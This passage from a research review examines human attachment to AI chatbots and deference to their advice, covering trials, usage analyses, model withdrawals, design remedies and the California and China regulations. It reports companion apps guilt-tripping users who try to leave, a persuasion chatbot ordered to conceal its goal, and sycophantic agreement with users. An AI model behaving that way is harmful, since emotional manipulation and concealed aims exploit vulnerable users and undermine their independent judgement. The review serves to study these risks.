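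At the other extreme, Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, found no increase in dependency. They asked 52 people at a university in Singapore to chat with ChatGPT as a friend for about five minutes each evening for five days, and to keep a journal for another five. Half chatted first. The table shows their average answers after each week.

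| | After chatting | After journaling |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency on AI (1–5) | 2.66 | 2.61 |
| Trust in AI (1–5) | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Empathy of the technology (0–100) | 67.8 | 51.6 |
| Self-esteem (1–4) | 2.63 | 2.72 |

People came to see the AI as much more empathetic without trusting it more or becoming more dependent on it. The dependency results were about five times as likely if chatting had no effect as if it had one. But five days is short, and the questions covered symptoms closer to addiction, such as feeling unsettled without AI. Any effect on those who chatted first could also have lasted into their journaling week, which would have hidden it.

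The difference in self-esteem was small and only just significant, and it was one of many outcomes the researchers explored. They say friendlike chats harmed self-esteem, but they did not measure it before the study, so journaling might equally have raised it.

These studies disagree on how quickly a bond forms, but none shows that most people become strongly attached within a few weeks. A short daily chat seems enough for people to find an AI empathetic. Sadness at the prospect of losing it takes longer to develop and affects some people much more than others.

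### Who becomes attached

Attachment theory predicts that people who worry about being abandoned will find a chatbot especially appealing, because it is always available and keeps responding. *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 168 regular ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25. Participants completed a standard questionnaire on attachment anxiety and avoidance in romantic relationships, rather than towards AI, and rated their experiences with ChatGPT. The researchers also analysed the chat histories of 105 participants.

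More anxious participants were more emotionally engaged with ChatGPT, which meant finding it easier to share struggles with it than with people, feeling relief afterwards and feeling understood. The correlation was 0.40, which is fairly strong for research of this kind. More anxious participants also trusted the accuracy of its information more, while more avoidant participants trusted it less. Anxious people did not worry significantly more about relying on ChatGPT, so those most drawn to it may not see themselves as at risk.

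According to the abstract, anxiety also predicted how likely people were to adopt ChatGPT's behavioural suggestions, which would link attachment style to deference. But the questions only covered whether ChatGPT had changed how participants wrote, learned new concepts or communicated professionally. A student who now writes tidier emails would score high, but that is little evidence of whether she would take ChatGPT's advice to leave her boyfriend.

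Little of this is visible in everyday chat histories. Anxious participants sent no more messages than others. The researchers read 100 messages that ten highly anxious users had sent to ChatGPT and found that 59 were about homework or technical problems. Only 13 were self-expression, including "Can you please love me?" Across all the histories, more anxious people used more emotional words and referred to themselves more often.

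Wang and colleagues measured everything at about the same time, so the anxiety may not have come before the chatbot use. Heavy use of a chatbot that always responds patiently might make someone less patient with human partners. But attachment styles are fairly stable, so it seems more likely that anxious people turn to the chatbot for reassurance.

Other user traits are also linked to attachment. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive became more emotionally dependent on it. Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues found that younger people and heavy users of AI were more likely to have used it for companionship. Chandra and colleagues report that gender and previous experience with AI affected attachment. None of these traits was assigned at random, so they are more useful for identifying who might become attached than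 for explaining why.

### Whether companionship does people good

Attachment might be worth having if it made people happier. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness, gave emotional support or helped people feel heard, and about as many that link companions to more loneliness and less contact with other people. The studies may disagree partly because a conversation can comfort someone for an evening without making them less lonely a year later.

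The trial by Kirk and colleagues fits that explanation. Participants felt slightly better after talking to a relationship-seeking AI than to a cold one (by 2.5 points out of 100), but the benefit shrank over the month. By the end, the AI's manner had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. The trial was large enough to rule out all but small effects on emotional health. The effects could still be larger for people who talk to an AI for hours, or for people who are very lonely, since most participants were not.

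Personal conversations did not improve emotional health either. After a month, people who discussed their own problems had marginally worse emotional health than those who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed their problems were no better or worse off, while those who debated policy had improved. Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal conversations take up time people could spend on something more beneficial. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the non-randomised comparison between the two studies.

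Zhang and colleagues followed people for much longer, surveying 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other personas, and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 108 had stopped using it. Those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, and later used them more for companionship and shared more about themselves. People who had mainly wanted companionship at the start later used chatbots more intensively. Intensive use and use for companionship therefore seemed to reinforce each other.

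Continued use also went with lower well-being, and people who used chatbots more spent less time with others in person. The researchers multiplied two estimates to see how much the lost contact might matter. Someone one standard deviation above average in chatbot use was 0.17 standard deviations below average in time spent with people, and each standard deviation of that time went with 0.14 of well-being:

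−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This is a very small effect. The abstract states that less in-person contact mainly explained the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, but the figures don't support "mainly". After the researchers accounted for time with other people, an association of −0.06 remained. It was not statistically significant, but it was about three times as large as the part explained by reduced contact.

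The order of events is also uncertain, because the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey. Spending evenings with a chatbot could leave someone less time for friends and make them unhappy. But someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and then turn to a chatbot for company, which might help them.

Attachment might also both help and harm users. *The User-In-Context Framework* describes a 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues in which people who used AI companions more often were more attached to them. The more attached people reported higher well-being, but also a less clear sense of who they were.

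## What attached users do differently

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues showed that a friendlier AI can leave people sadder to lose it. That affects their decisions only if attached people also follow the AI's advice more.

### Why attachment and deference might go together

If the people most attached to an AI also follow its advice most often, the attachment may have caused the deference. For example, if Maria had spent months telling the AI about her ward and her family, she might check its recommendation about the job less carefully, or feel disloyal for rejecting it.

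Trust could also have caused both the attachment and the deference. Someone who believed from the start that the AI was knowledgeable and well-meaning would be more likely to confide in it and to do what it recommended. In that case, making them less attached would not make them defer less.

Attached users may keep comfort and facts apart, and so defer to AI no more than other people do. A user might talk to a companion app about homesickness and ask a different system about mortgages. Colombatto and colleagues found that frequent users of social AI took less of ChatGPT's advice about populations, which fits this explanation. However, most people who use AI for company use a general-purpose assistant, so many of them get comfort and facts from the same system.

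An experiment could separate these explanations by increasing attachment in a randomly chosen group and later giving everyone the same advice. The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes close, because its relationship-seeking AI increased both attachment and, slightly, self-reported reliance. But that AI was also more sycophantic, which could have increased reliance even if attachment had no effect. A stronger study would measure attachment partway through, then count how often people followed wrong advice over the following weeks.

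### Attached people ask more often

*Seeking With Sentiment* (Zhang and Sreepada, 2026) reports a summer 2025 survey of 900 US adults who used generative AI at least twice a week. Participants rated their emotional bond with the AI from 1 to 7, and the average was 2.7, so the typical bond was weak. They also rated how much they trusted its information (4.4 on average) and how often they used it to look for four kinds of information.

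More attached people looked for all four kinds more often. Zhang and Sreepada split this link into two parts. Attached people trusted AI more, and people who trusted it more asked it more often, so one part runs through trust. For personal advice, each extra point of attachment went with 0.366 points more trust, and each extra point of trust went with 0.460 points more advice-seeking:

0.366 × 0.460 ≈ 0.17

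The other part is any link between attachment and asking that remains after the researchers account for trust. The table gives both parts in points on the 7-point frequency scale for each extra point of attachment.

| Information sought | Through trust | Remaining link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Politics | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Health | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
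| Science | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The total is twice as large for personal advice as for science, which gives some support to the idea that people separate comfort from facts. But attached people also asked more science questions, so the separation is far from complete.

Trust explains only part of these links. For personal advice, the part it leaves unexplained is twice as large as the part it explains. But the trust questions were mostly about whether AI's information and recommendations are reliable. Someone might also confide in an AI because she believes it means well, and that kind of trust could account for some of what remains.

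The survey can't show what caused what. Zhang and Sreepada acknowledge that asking an AI for information may make people attached to it. The results would also be the same if people had trusted the AI first and grown attached later, because participants answered all the questions at one time. The survey also measured how often people asked, not whether they followed the AI's recommendations. Someone could ask about her boyfriend every night and ignore every answer, although asking often gives her more chances to defer.

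Attachment was more strongly linked to trust among people who saw AI as risky (0.42 points of trust per point of attachment) than among people who saw less risk (0.29), the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that an emotional bond can override worries about risk. Alternatively, people who saw little risk may have already trusted AI, leaving less room for attachment to increase their trust. The risk questions also covered topics like disinformation and privacy, and a person can worry about those while trusting a chatbot's answer about a rash.

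In *I Like You Better Than People*, Kim Da-un (2026) reports on a Korean survey of 1,110 young job seekers, in which 70% had confided in a generative AI and 76% of those had at some point acted on its advice. The second figure is close to the 75.6% in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, where people had talked to the AI for only 20 minutes, but the two questions differ too much for a fair comparison. Kim gives no figure for people who had never confided in an AI, so the survey can't show whether confiding made any difference.

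### How users describe their own trust

In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 adults who used AI for emotional support at least once a week. Over two weeks, participants wrote 92 diary entries about their conversations, and most shared transcripts. The researchers then interviewed every participant.

Many participants remembered trust coming first. Some had started out sceptical, and nine had drifted from practical questions into emotional ones. Eleven said they came to trust the AI after checking its answers, for example against a doctor's advice. Seventeen had learned to shape its replies. Eleven described a later stage in which they used it habitually and felt close to it, and one said starting a conversation now "kind of happens automatically".

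These accounts fit the idea that trust leads to attachment, but they rely on memory and come only from people who kept using AI. Anyone who became attached quickly and then stopped using AI, perhaps after bad advice, would not have qualified for the study. Participants also said that trust, habit and closeness had grown together, so it is hard to tell which caused the others.

Feeling close to the AI did not seem to stop people from questioning it. Twenty-one participants described themselves as in control of the conversation, and most said they judged the AI's answers for themselves. One called its advice "a really valuable data point" to combine with everything else she knew.

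This shows that people can be fond of an AI and still believe they are thinking independently. It is weaker evidence that they actually are, since people in Shaw and Nave's experiments grew more confident with an AI that was wrong half the time. Participants also had no way to check some of the advice. One was afraid that an abusive relative would find him, and the AI told him that it had seen many people in his situation and that none of their abusers had found them. A chatbot has no such record of past cases.

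Participants said they trusted the AI more once they had taught it to respond the way they wanted. But an AI that has learned what someone likes to hear may repeat that person's own opinion back more confidently, and half the participants worried about this kind of sycophancy.

The study excluded people taking medication for their mental health, and 8 of its 32 participants dropped out. Those who remained were willing to write about their conversations for two weeks, so they may have been unusually thoughtful users.

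### Authority and attachment in real conversations

Some people tell an AI that they let it run their lives, though few would admit this in a survey. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs of "disempowerment potential", which means that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

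The researchers distinguish it from deference, which they consider often harmless. Still, two of their three measures are close to deference as this report defines it. One is letting the AI make value judgements, as when someone keeps asking whether she is a good person. The other is letting it make personal decisions, such as what to text an ex-partner.

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. A user who told the AI that it understood her better than anyone would count as moderately attached, and a user who no longer knew who she was without it would count as severely attached. For authority, a moderate rating meant that the user regularly placed the AI's judgement above their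 own, and a severe rating meant that they submitted to it completely.

More than 95% of these ratings were within one level of the human ratings. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Sign in the conversation | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
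|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to the AI | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Handing over value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Handing over decisions or actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The figures for authority are the least reliable. Severe cases oddly outnumber moderate ones, and some of them were clearly not what the researchers were looking for. They found 15 to 20 cases with lines like "Problem solved, my master" in computer code or the AI's own replies. In the second most common pattern in the group, users made the AI call *them* master, which is the reverse of deference.

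The more attached a user seemed, the more likely the conversation was to show moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Among conversations that did, more attached users also more often showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. Attachment and treating the AI as an authority had the strongest links with these signs. Some users, for example, sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then came back to say they regretted it and should have listened to their intuition.

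This is some of the most direct evidence from everyday use that attached people hand over more of their judgement, but it has several weaknesses. The overall measure also counted conversations in which Claude deferred to the user by confirming their false beliefs. One model rated both attachment and surrendered judgement from the same transcript, so the same few emotional sentences may have raised both scores. The definitions of authority and surrendered judgement partly overlap, since telling an AI that it knows better is already a way of surrendering judgement. A crisis could also make someone cling to the AI and ask it what to do. Because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, they could not tell whether the attachment or the surrender came first.

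Much of the deference also occurs without moderate or severe attachment. The researchers analysed 13,172 conversations in which users handed over decisions to a moderate or severe degree, but only 4,150 with moderate or severe attachment. Even if all 4,150 were among the 13,172, about two thirds of the larger group would show mild attachment at most. Preventing attachment would therefore leave most of this behaviour in place, unless milder attachment also causes much of it.

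The topic seems to matter a great deal, as it did in Kirk and colleagues' trial. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Anthropic adds that users usually asked outright what to do or whether they were wrong, and Claude told them, so they were not being passively manipulated.

### OpenAI's figures on emotional reliance

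In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of users' attachment to ChatGPT. Gizmodo reports that about 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages in a given week showed potentially heightened attachment, which comes to 1.2 million people and 5.4 million messages. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week show severe mental distress* (2025), the company had 800 million weekly users at the time and worked with 170 mental health experts.

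That is only four or five such messages per person, so the figure probably includes people who said something affectionate a few times as well as people in serious trouble. It also excludes anyone who is attached but never says so. Anthropic reports rates per conversation and OpenAI reports them per user or per message, so the rates can't be compared to tell which company's users are more attached.

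OpenAI's estimates don't cover whether attached users followed ChatGPT's advice, but they suggest that most people who ask for advice show no obvious attachment. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, describes a document that an OpenAI employee gave to the New York Times. The document put requests for life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, and nearly half of those were about relationships and other problems between people. The 0.03% estimate for attachment is a share of messages rather than conversations, but that difference can't explain so large a gap.

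### When a familiar AI disappears

Companies sometimes change or remove an AI that people are attached to. Users don't choose when this happens, so if many of them suddenly become distressed afterwards, it is hard to explain this by saying that unhappy people had gradually taken up the product. These changes are therefore a natural test of attachment, but not of deference.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Around the same time, Luka stopped Replika's companions from engaging in erotic role play, in Italy and elsewhere. Companions that had been affectionate for months or years turned their users away. Many users said that the partner they knew was gone, and moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide prevention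 services. In March, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues later studied posts about the change and ran related experiments. Users who felt that their companion had lost its identity mourned it more and valued the new version less. Because the update had removed intimacy rather than information, these users were missing more than a useful source of advice. Volpato and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people also mourned AI companions after other major software changes.

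Some ChatGPT users reacted in a similar way, even though ChatGPT was not built as a companion. OpenAI had seen hints of this in 2024, when outside testers of a new voice mode told the chatbot "I'll miss you" as their access ended, according to MIT Media Lab. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu of models. Users protested so strongly that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days.

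OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, and users protested again. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates how many people wanted to keep it, because free users could not choose it. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be several hundred thousand people.

*Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) describes an analysis of 137,154 posts from a ChatGPT forum. Signs of emotional dependence began rising almost as soon as GPT-4o came out, and at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5 involved emotional engagement. The researchers contrast this with an OpenAI estimate of 1.9%, but that figure appears to be the share of all ChatGPT messages that concern relationships and personal reflection. The two numbers don't conflict, because attached users are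 bound to be overrepresented among people who complain about losing a model.

### Preferring a less capable model

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on tests of reasoning and coding, yet some users wanted the older model back. This suggests that attachment depends more on a familiar manner than on capability, which fits the finding by Kirk and colleagues that people grew attached to a friendlier AI without finding it more helpful.

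Not everyone who complained was attached. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and OpenAI admitted that a technical fault had made GPT-5 seem less intelligent on its first day. Preferring GPT-4o could also be rational, since it may have been better company or better at helping someone write a story, which tests of mathematics don't measure.

The protests don't show that attached users followed GPT-4o's advice more readily, but attachment could also harm people's decisions by affecting which adviser they consult. Suppose Maria keeps using an older model that gets 20 questions in 100 wrong, when a newer one would get 10 wrong. If she accepts half of all wrong answers from either model, she will accept 10 from the old one, compared with 5 from the new one. She ends up acting on twice as many mistakes, even though she is no more willing to defer. The problem would be worse if she liked the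 old model because it agreed with her.

Withdrawing a model could also test deference directly if the company recorded whether users followed advice before and after the change. If attachment increases deference, the most attached users should become less willing to follow advice when an unfamiliar model replaces the old one, even if the new advice is better. If their deference comes from trust in AI in general, they should follow the new model's advice about as readily as the old one's.

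### Wanting to protect an AI

Some of the people who campaigned for GPT-4o spoke as if they were rescuing it. De Freitas offers an explanation in the May 2026 working paper *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. He argues that people relate to AI companions both as sources of care and as beings that need it, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*.

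De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they have advantages over human partners as sources of care. They answer instantly, affirm users steadily and almost never reject anyone. In one study he cites, Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships, so his account may fit companion apps better than it fits ChatGPT or Claude.

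Companions also act as if they had feelings, and users can come to feel responsible for them. Some apps take advantage of this. An audit of five major companion platforms found that when users signalled they were about to leave, all five used emotionally manipulative tactics, such as making them feel guilty for going.

Caring for an AI is different from deferring to it. In Bowlby's theory, people turn for comfort to someone they see as stronger and wiser, and it would be natural to take that person's advice. In caregiving, the stronger person looks after the weaker one. Parents love and protect their small children, for example, but don't rely on their judgment. A user who sees an AI as fragile might therefore take its advice less seriously.

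But a protective user may still do what the AI wants. Suppose an AI companion tells Maria that it will be lonely if a new job leaves her less time to talk, and she turns the job down. She has not adopted the AI's judgement about her career, and may even think it is wrong but be making a sacrifice for its sake. An observer who saw only that the AI had objected and that Maria had turned the job down would probably call this deference.

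Researchers could tell deference apart from a wish to spare the AI's feelings by changing what users know about the AI. Learning that it often gives bad career advice should make deferential users less likely to follow that advice, but should matter much less to users trying to spare its feelings. Learning that it has no feelings to hurt should mainly make the second group less likely to follow the advice.

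The difference between deferring to an AI and wanting to protect it matters more as systems become more capable. Evidence that an AI makes mistakes might persuade people to stop relying on it, but might not persuade those who want to protect it to accept its correction or shutdown. Someone could also both obey a highly capable AI and want to defend it, if it seemed wise but vulnerable.

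## How design and law can limit attachment and overreliance

Companies and lawmakers have tried remedies for both overreliance on AI and attachment to it, but a remedy for one may do little for the other. People who accept an AI's bad advice need a reason to check it, whereas those who are miserable without the AI may need a different kind of comfort or more contact with others.

### Making bad advice easier to catch

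A chatbot that sounds equally sure of everything doesn't help people tell which answers to check. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested the effect of expressing uncertainty on 404 people who answered medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect. This only works if the AI expresses doubt about the answers most likely to be wrong, because people will probably learn to ignore the hedges if it hedges on everything.

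A system can also ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Maria would have to write down what she was inclined to do and why, and could then compare that with the AI's recommendation. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this design with 199 people, along with two others: a delay before the advice appeared, and a button people had to press to see it. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing the AI's explanation did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company competing for users has little reason to adopt them. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't.

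Evidence helps if checking it takes less work than solving the problem. In 2023 experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to verify, but did little when checking took as much work as solving the maze. A link to a page giving a drug's maximum dose could help in the same way. A long argument might increase overreliance, since explanations seem to be why people accepted wrong answers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. A link also helps only if people open it, and many participants in the quiz by Yazan and colleagues probably wouldn't have. No link could settle whether Maria should move, but the AI could separate facts she can check, such as rents in the new city, from its guess about how happy she would be there.

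Warnings that interrupt a conversation can cause stress, and research has found that people pay less attention to security warnings the more often they see them. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a browser tool that flags risks in people's chats with ChatGPT and Claude. Participants saw its warnings for only about a week, which was too short to tell whether they would keep noticing them. The study did not establish whether the warnings were accurate or changed what anyone did later. It also couldn't fully separate trust in the chatbot from confidence that the tool was watching it, and that confidence could itself make people less careful.

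### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

People may be more careful if they know an AI is trying to change their minds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) with 1,500 UK adults, who exchanged a few messages with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal.

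The chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with one. For people who had seen its instructions, the shift was only 6.3 points. They also reported mentally arguing against it more and rated it about 5 points colder. The researchers chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive, so the size of the effect may not apply to other topics. They did not measure whether anyone made a different decision.

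The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the AI's orders to hide its goal, which would make any AI look suspicious. An ordinary assistant may have nothing as suspicious to disclose, but a similar notice could tell users of a companion app that its maker had instructed it to keep them talking, if that were true. Such notices depend on the company being honest. They would also fail if the AI had learned a goal its developers didn't know about, a case that particularly worries safety researchers.

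### Reminders and breaks

Several laws require chatbots to remind people that they are not human, on the theory that people who remember this are less likely to become attached. The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gives some reason to doubt this. In every group, 98% to 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI, even without a label. The label did not meaningfully change how warmly they felt towards the AI. But these people had talked briefly to an unfamiliar chatbot about policy, so the result may not apply to someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year.

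In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could harm such a person (summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). They point out that people with AI companions generally know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because a machine won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to increase closeness, so a reminder might strengthen the attachment by encouraging them to confide more. It could also make isolated people feel more alone and, in extreme cases, lead them to think of dying in order to join the AI.

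This argument is based on related research rather than a direct test, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call finding out when to give reminders a research priority. A direct test would randomly assign regular users of companion apps to see reminders or not, then track their attachment and distress for several weeks. Until someone runs one, the evidence doesn't show that reminders reduce attachment or that they commonly cause harm.

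Designers could also make the AI seem less humanlike. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is the original report of the 21-day trial described earlier, which compared a companion chatbot with word games. People who wanted more social connection were more likely to attribute humanlike mental qualities to the chatbot, and those who did so reported more effects on their relationships with family and friends. The trial did not randomly vary how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so it can't show that a less humanlike one would have affected them less. Reminding people that a chatbot is a machine might not change how humanlike it seems, because they can know this and still believe it understands them.

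Reminders to take a break are meant to limit how long people use an AI. They might help someone who talks to an AI all night, but they would miss many people who are becoming attached. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues chatted for only minutes a day, so a reminder after three hours would never have reached them.

### Comfort that leaves people able to cope

The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that companies could reduce attachment by making their systems less relationship-seeking. But attachment peaked at a moderate setting, so toning down a very effusive AI only slightly could increase it. Companies might also worry that a less relationship-seeking AI would comfort people less.

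*How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (Wang, 2026) tested whether an AI can comfort people in a way that leaves them less reliant on it. In Guangzhou, China, 380 adults recalled a recent, mildly upsetting event and discussed it with a companion based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The AI acknowledged the emotion in every conversation. For half of the participants, it also suggested another way to see the event and helped them choose something to do about it. For the other half, it gave repeated reassurance, stressed that it was always available and encouraged them to come back for comfort. If Maria had said she dreaded leaving her ward, the first version might have asked how she could stay in touch with her colleagues, while the second might have told her that she could always talk to it.

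Participants then read about another upsetting situation and wrote how they would handle it, without the AI. The table shows the averages for the two groups. Scales run from 1 to 7 unless otherwise noted.

| | AI encouraged coping | AI gave reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth of the AI | 5.58 | 5.69 |
| Fall in negative feelings after the chat | 1.67 | 1.61 |
| Fall in negative feelings during the task without AI | 0.99 | 0.71 |
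| Quality of the written response (0–12) | 7.92 | 7.56 |
| Belief that they would need the AI to feel better | 3.31 | 4.32 |
| Intention to rely on the AI | 3.05 | 3.68 |

The two styles felt about equally warm and gave about equal relief. But people whose AI had encouraged coping managed slightly better without it, and were less inclined to think they needed it. "Reliance" here means turning to the AI first, seeking repeated reassurance from it and expecting discomfort without it, which is closer to attachment than to deference. The experiment had no neutral AI, so it can't show whether reassurance increased reliance or encouraging people to cope reduced it.

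People's beliefs and intentions may have differed partly because they were repeating what the AI had just told them. When Wang removed the questions closest to the AI's own wording, the gap in intended reliance shrank from 0.63 to 0.41 points. The written task has a similar problem, since raters gave credit for the kinds of coping that one AI had just taught. At the end, participants could ask for another AI reply or continue with written guidance. Of those who had received reassurance, 37% asked for the AI, compared with 28% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

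Each conversation also lasted only three turns. Wang therefore describes the results as short-term beliefs and intentions, not emotional dependence. It would take a trial lasting weeks to show whether people given reassurance actually came back more often. Even so, encouraging coping seems a good default for an AI, because it did not measurably reduce participants' comfort.

Designers can also make it easier for users to leave. For teenagers' companion chatbots, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) recommends letting users delete the AI's memories and leave without emotional pressure, such as displays of jealousy, neediness or distress from the AI. These proposals are untested, but they would prohibit the guilt-inducing farewells that an audit found on five major companion platforms.

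Chatbots might address loneliness more directly by referring users to other people. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Each day they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the AI did no better than the journal. However, the researchers supplied the other student, so a chatbot that just tells a lonely person to call a friend may be recommending something they can't do.

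### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents describing how their models should behave. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec. The section is meant to keep users connected to the wider world, and it discourages replies that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Under the Model Spec, models should also avoid sycophancy.

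Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats reliance as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should respond differently to someone who has said they want to improve. Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares whether the person has other sources of support. The constitution also opposes flattery and design that encourages compulsive use.

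Published evidence is too limited to show that models reliably meet these aims. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that expert reviewers found 42% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. In an automated test, 97% of the updated model's replies met the company's standard, compared with 50% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test, and neither figure measures whether users became less attached.

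Results from an outside benchmark are less encouraging. *INTIMA* (2025) scores whether a model's replies encourage companionship, for example by presenting the AI as better than human company, or maintain boundaries, for example by suggesting that the user talk to a person. The four models tested, all from 2025 and including one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, encouraged companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. However, all four predate Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's new section. The benchmark also counts some ordinary friendliness as encouraging companionship, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model broke its developer's rules.

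### California's law

California's law on companion chatbots, signed by the governor in October 2025, took effect in January 2026. The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, along with certain video game characters and voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it could plausibly cover a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT.

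California's companion chatbot law requires companies to tell users that the chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway. Nearly all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants recognised the AI without a label, so the law might not require the notice for a text chatbot like theirs.

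Companies must do more for users they know are minors. They must tell these users that they are talking to an AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling minors to engage in sexual conduct. For users of any age, companies need a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, they must report each year how many referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

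The law does little about attachment among adults. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, and to remind every user at least every three hours that the chatbot was artificial. Technology trade groups opposed that version, and neither requirement survived in that form. The final law also doesn't cover the quality of ordinary advice, so it would not help Maria if a chatbot gave her a poor recommendation about her job.

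### China's rules

China's rules address emotional dependence more directly. Five government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026). The rules cover services for the public that imitate a human's personality, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction.

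According to Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, companies must detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis, limit excessive use and give users control over their personal data. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that the rules require safety assessments and give extra protection to minors and elderly people. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* notes that companies must also give users a convenient way to exit. Limits on excessive use have the same weakness as break reminders, but the right to exit could help users whose companion makes it hard to leave.

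Distress detection is more ambitious than anything in California's law, but it requires companies to analyse conversations that users may consider private. It will also sometimes be wrong, and unnecessary interventions could discourage people from confiding in anyone.

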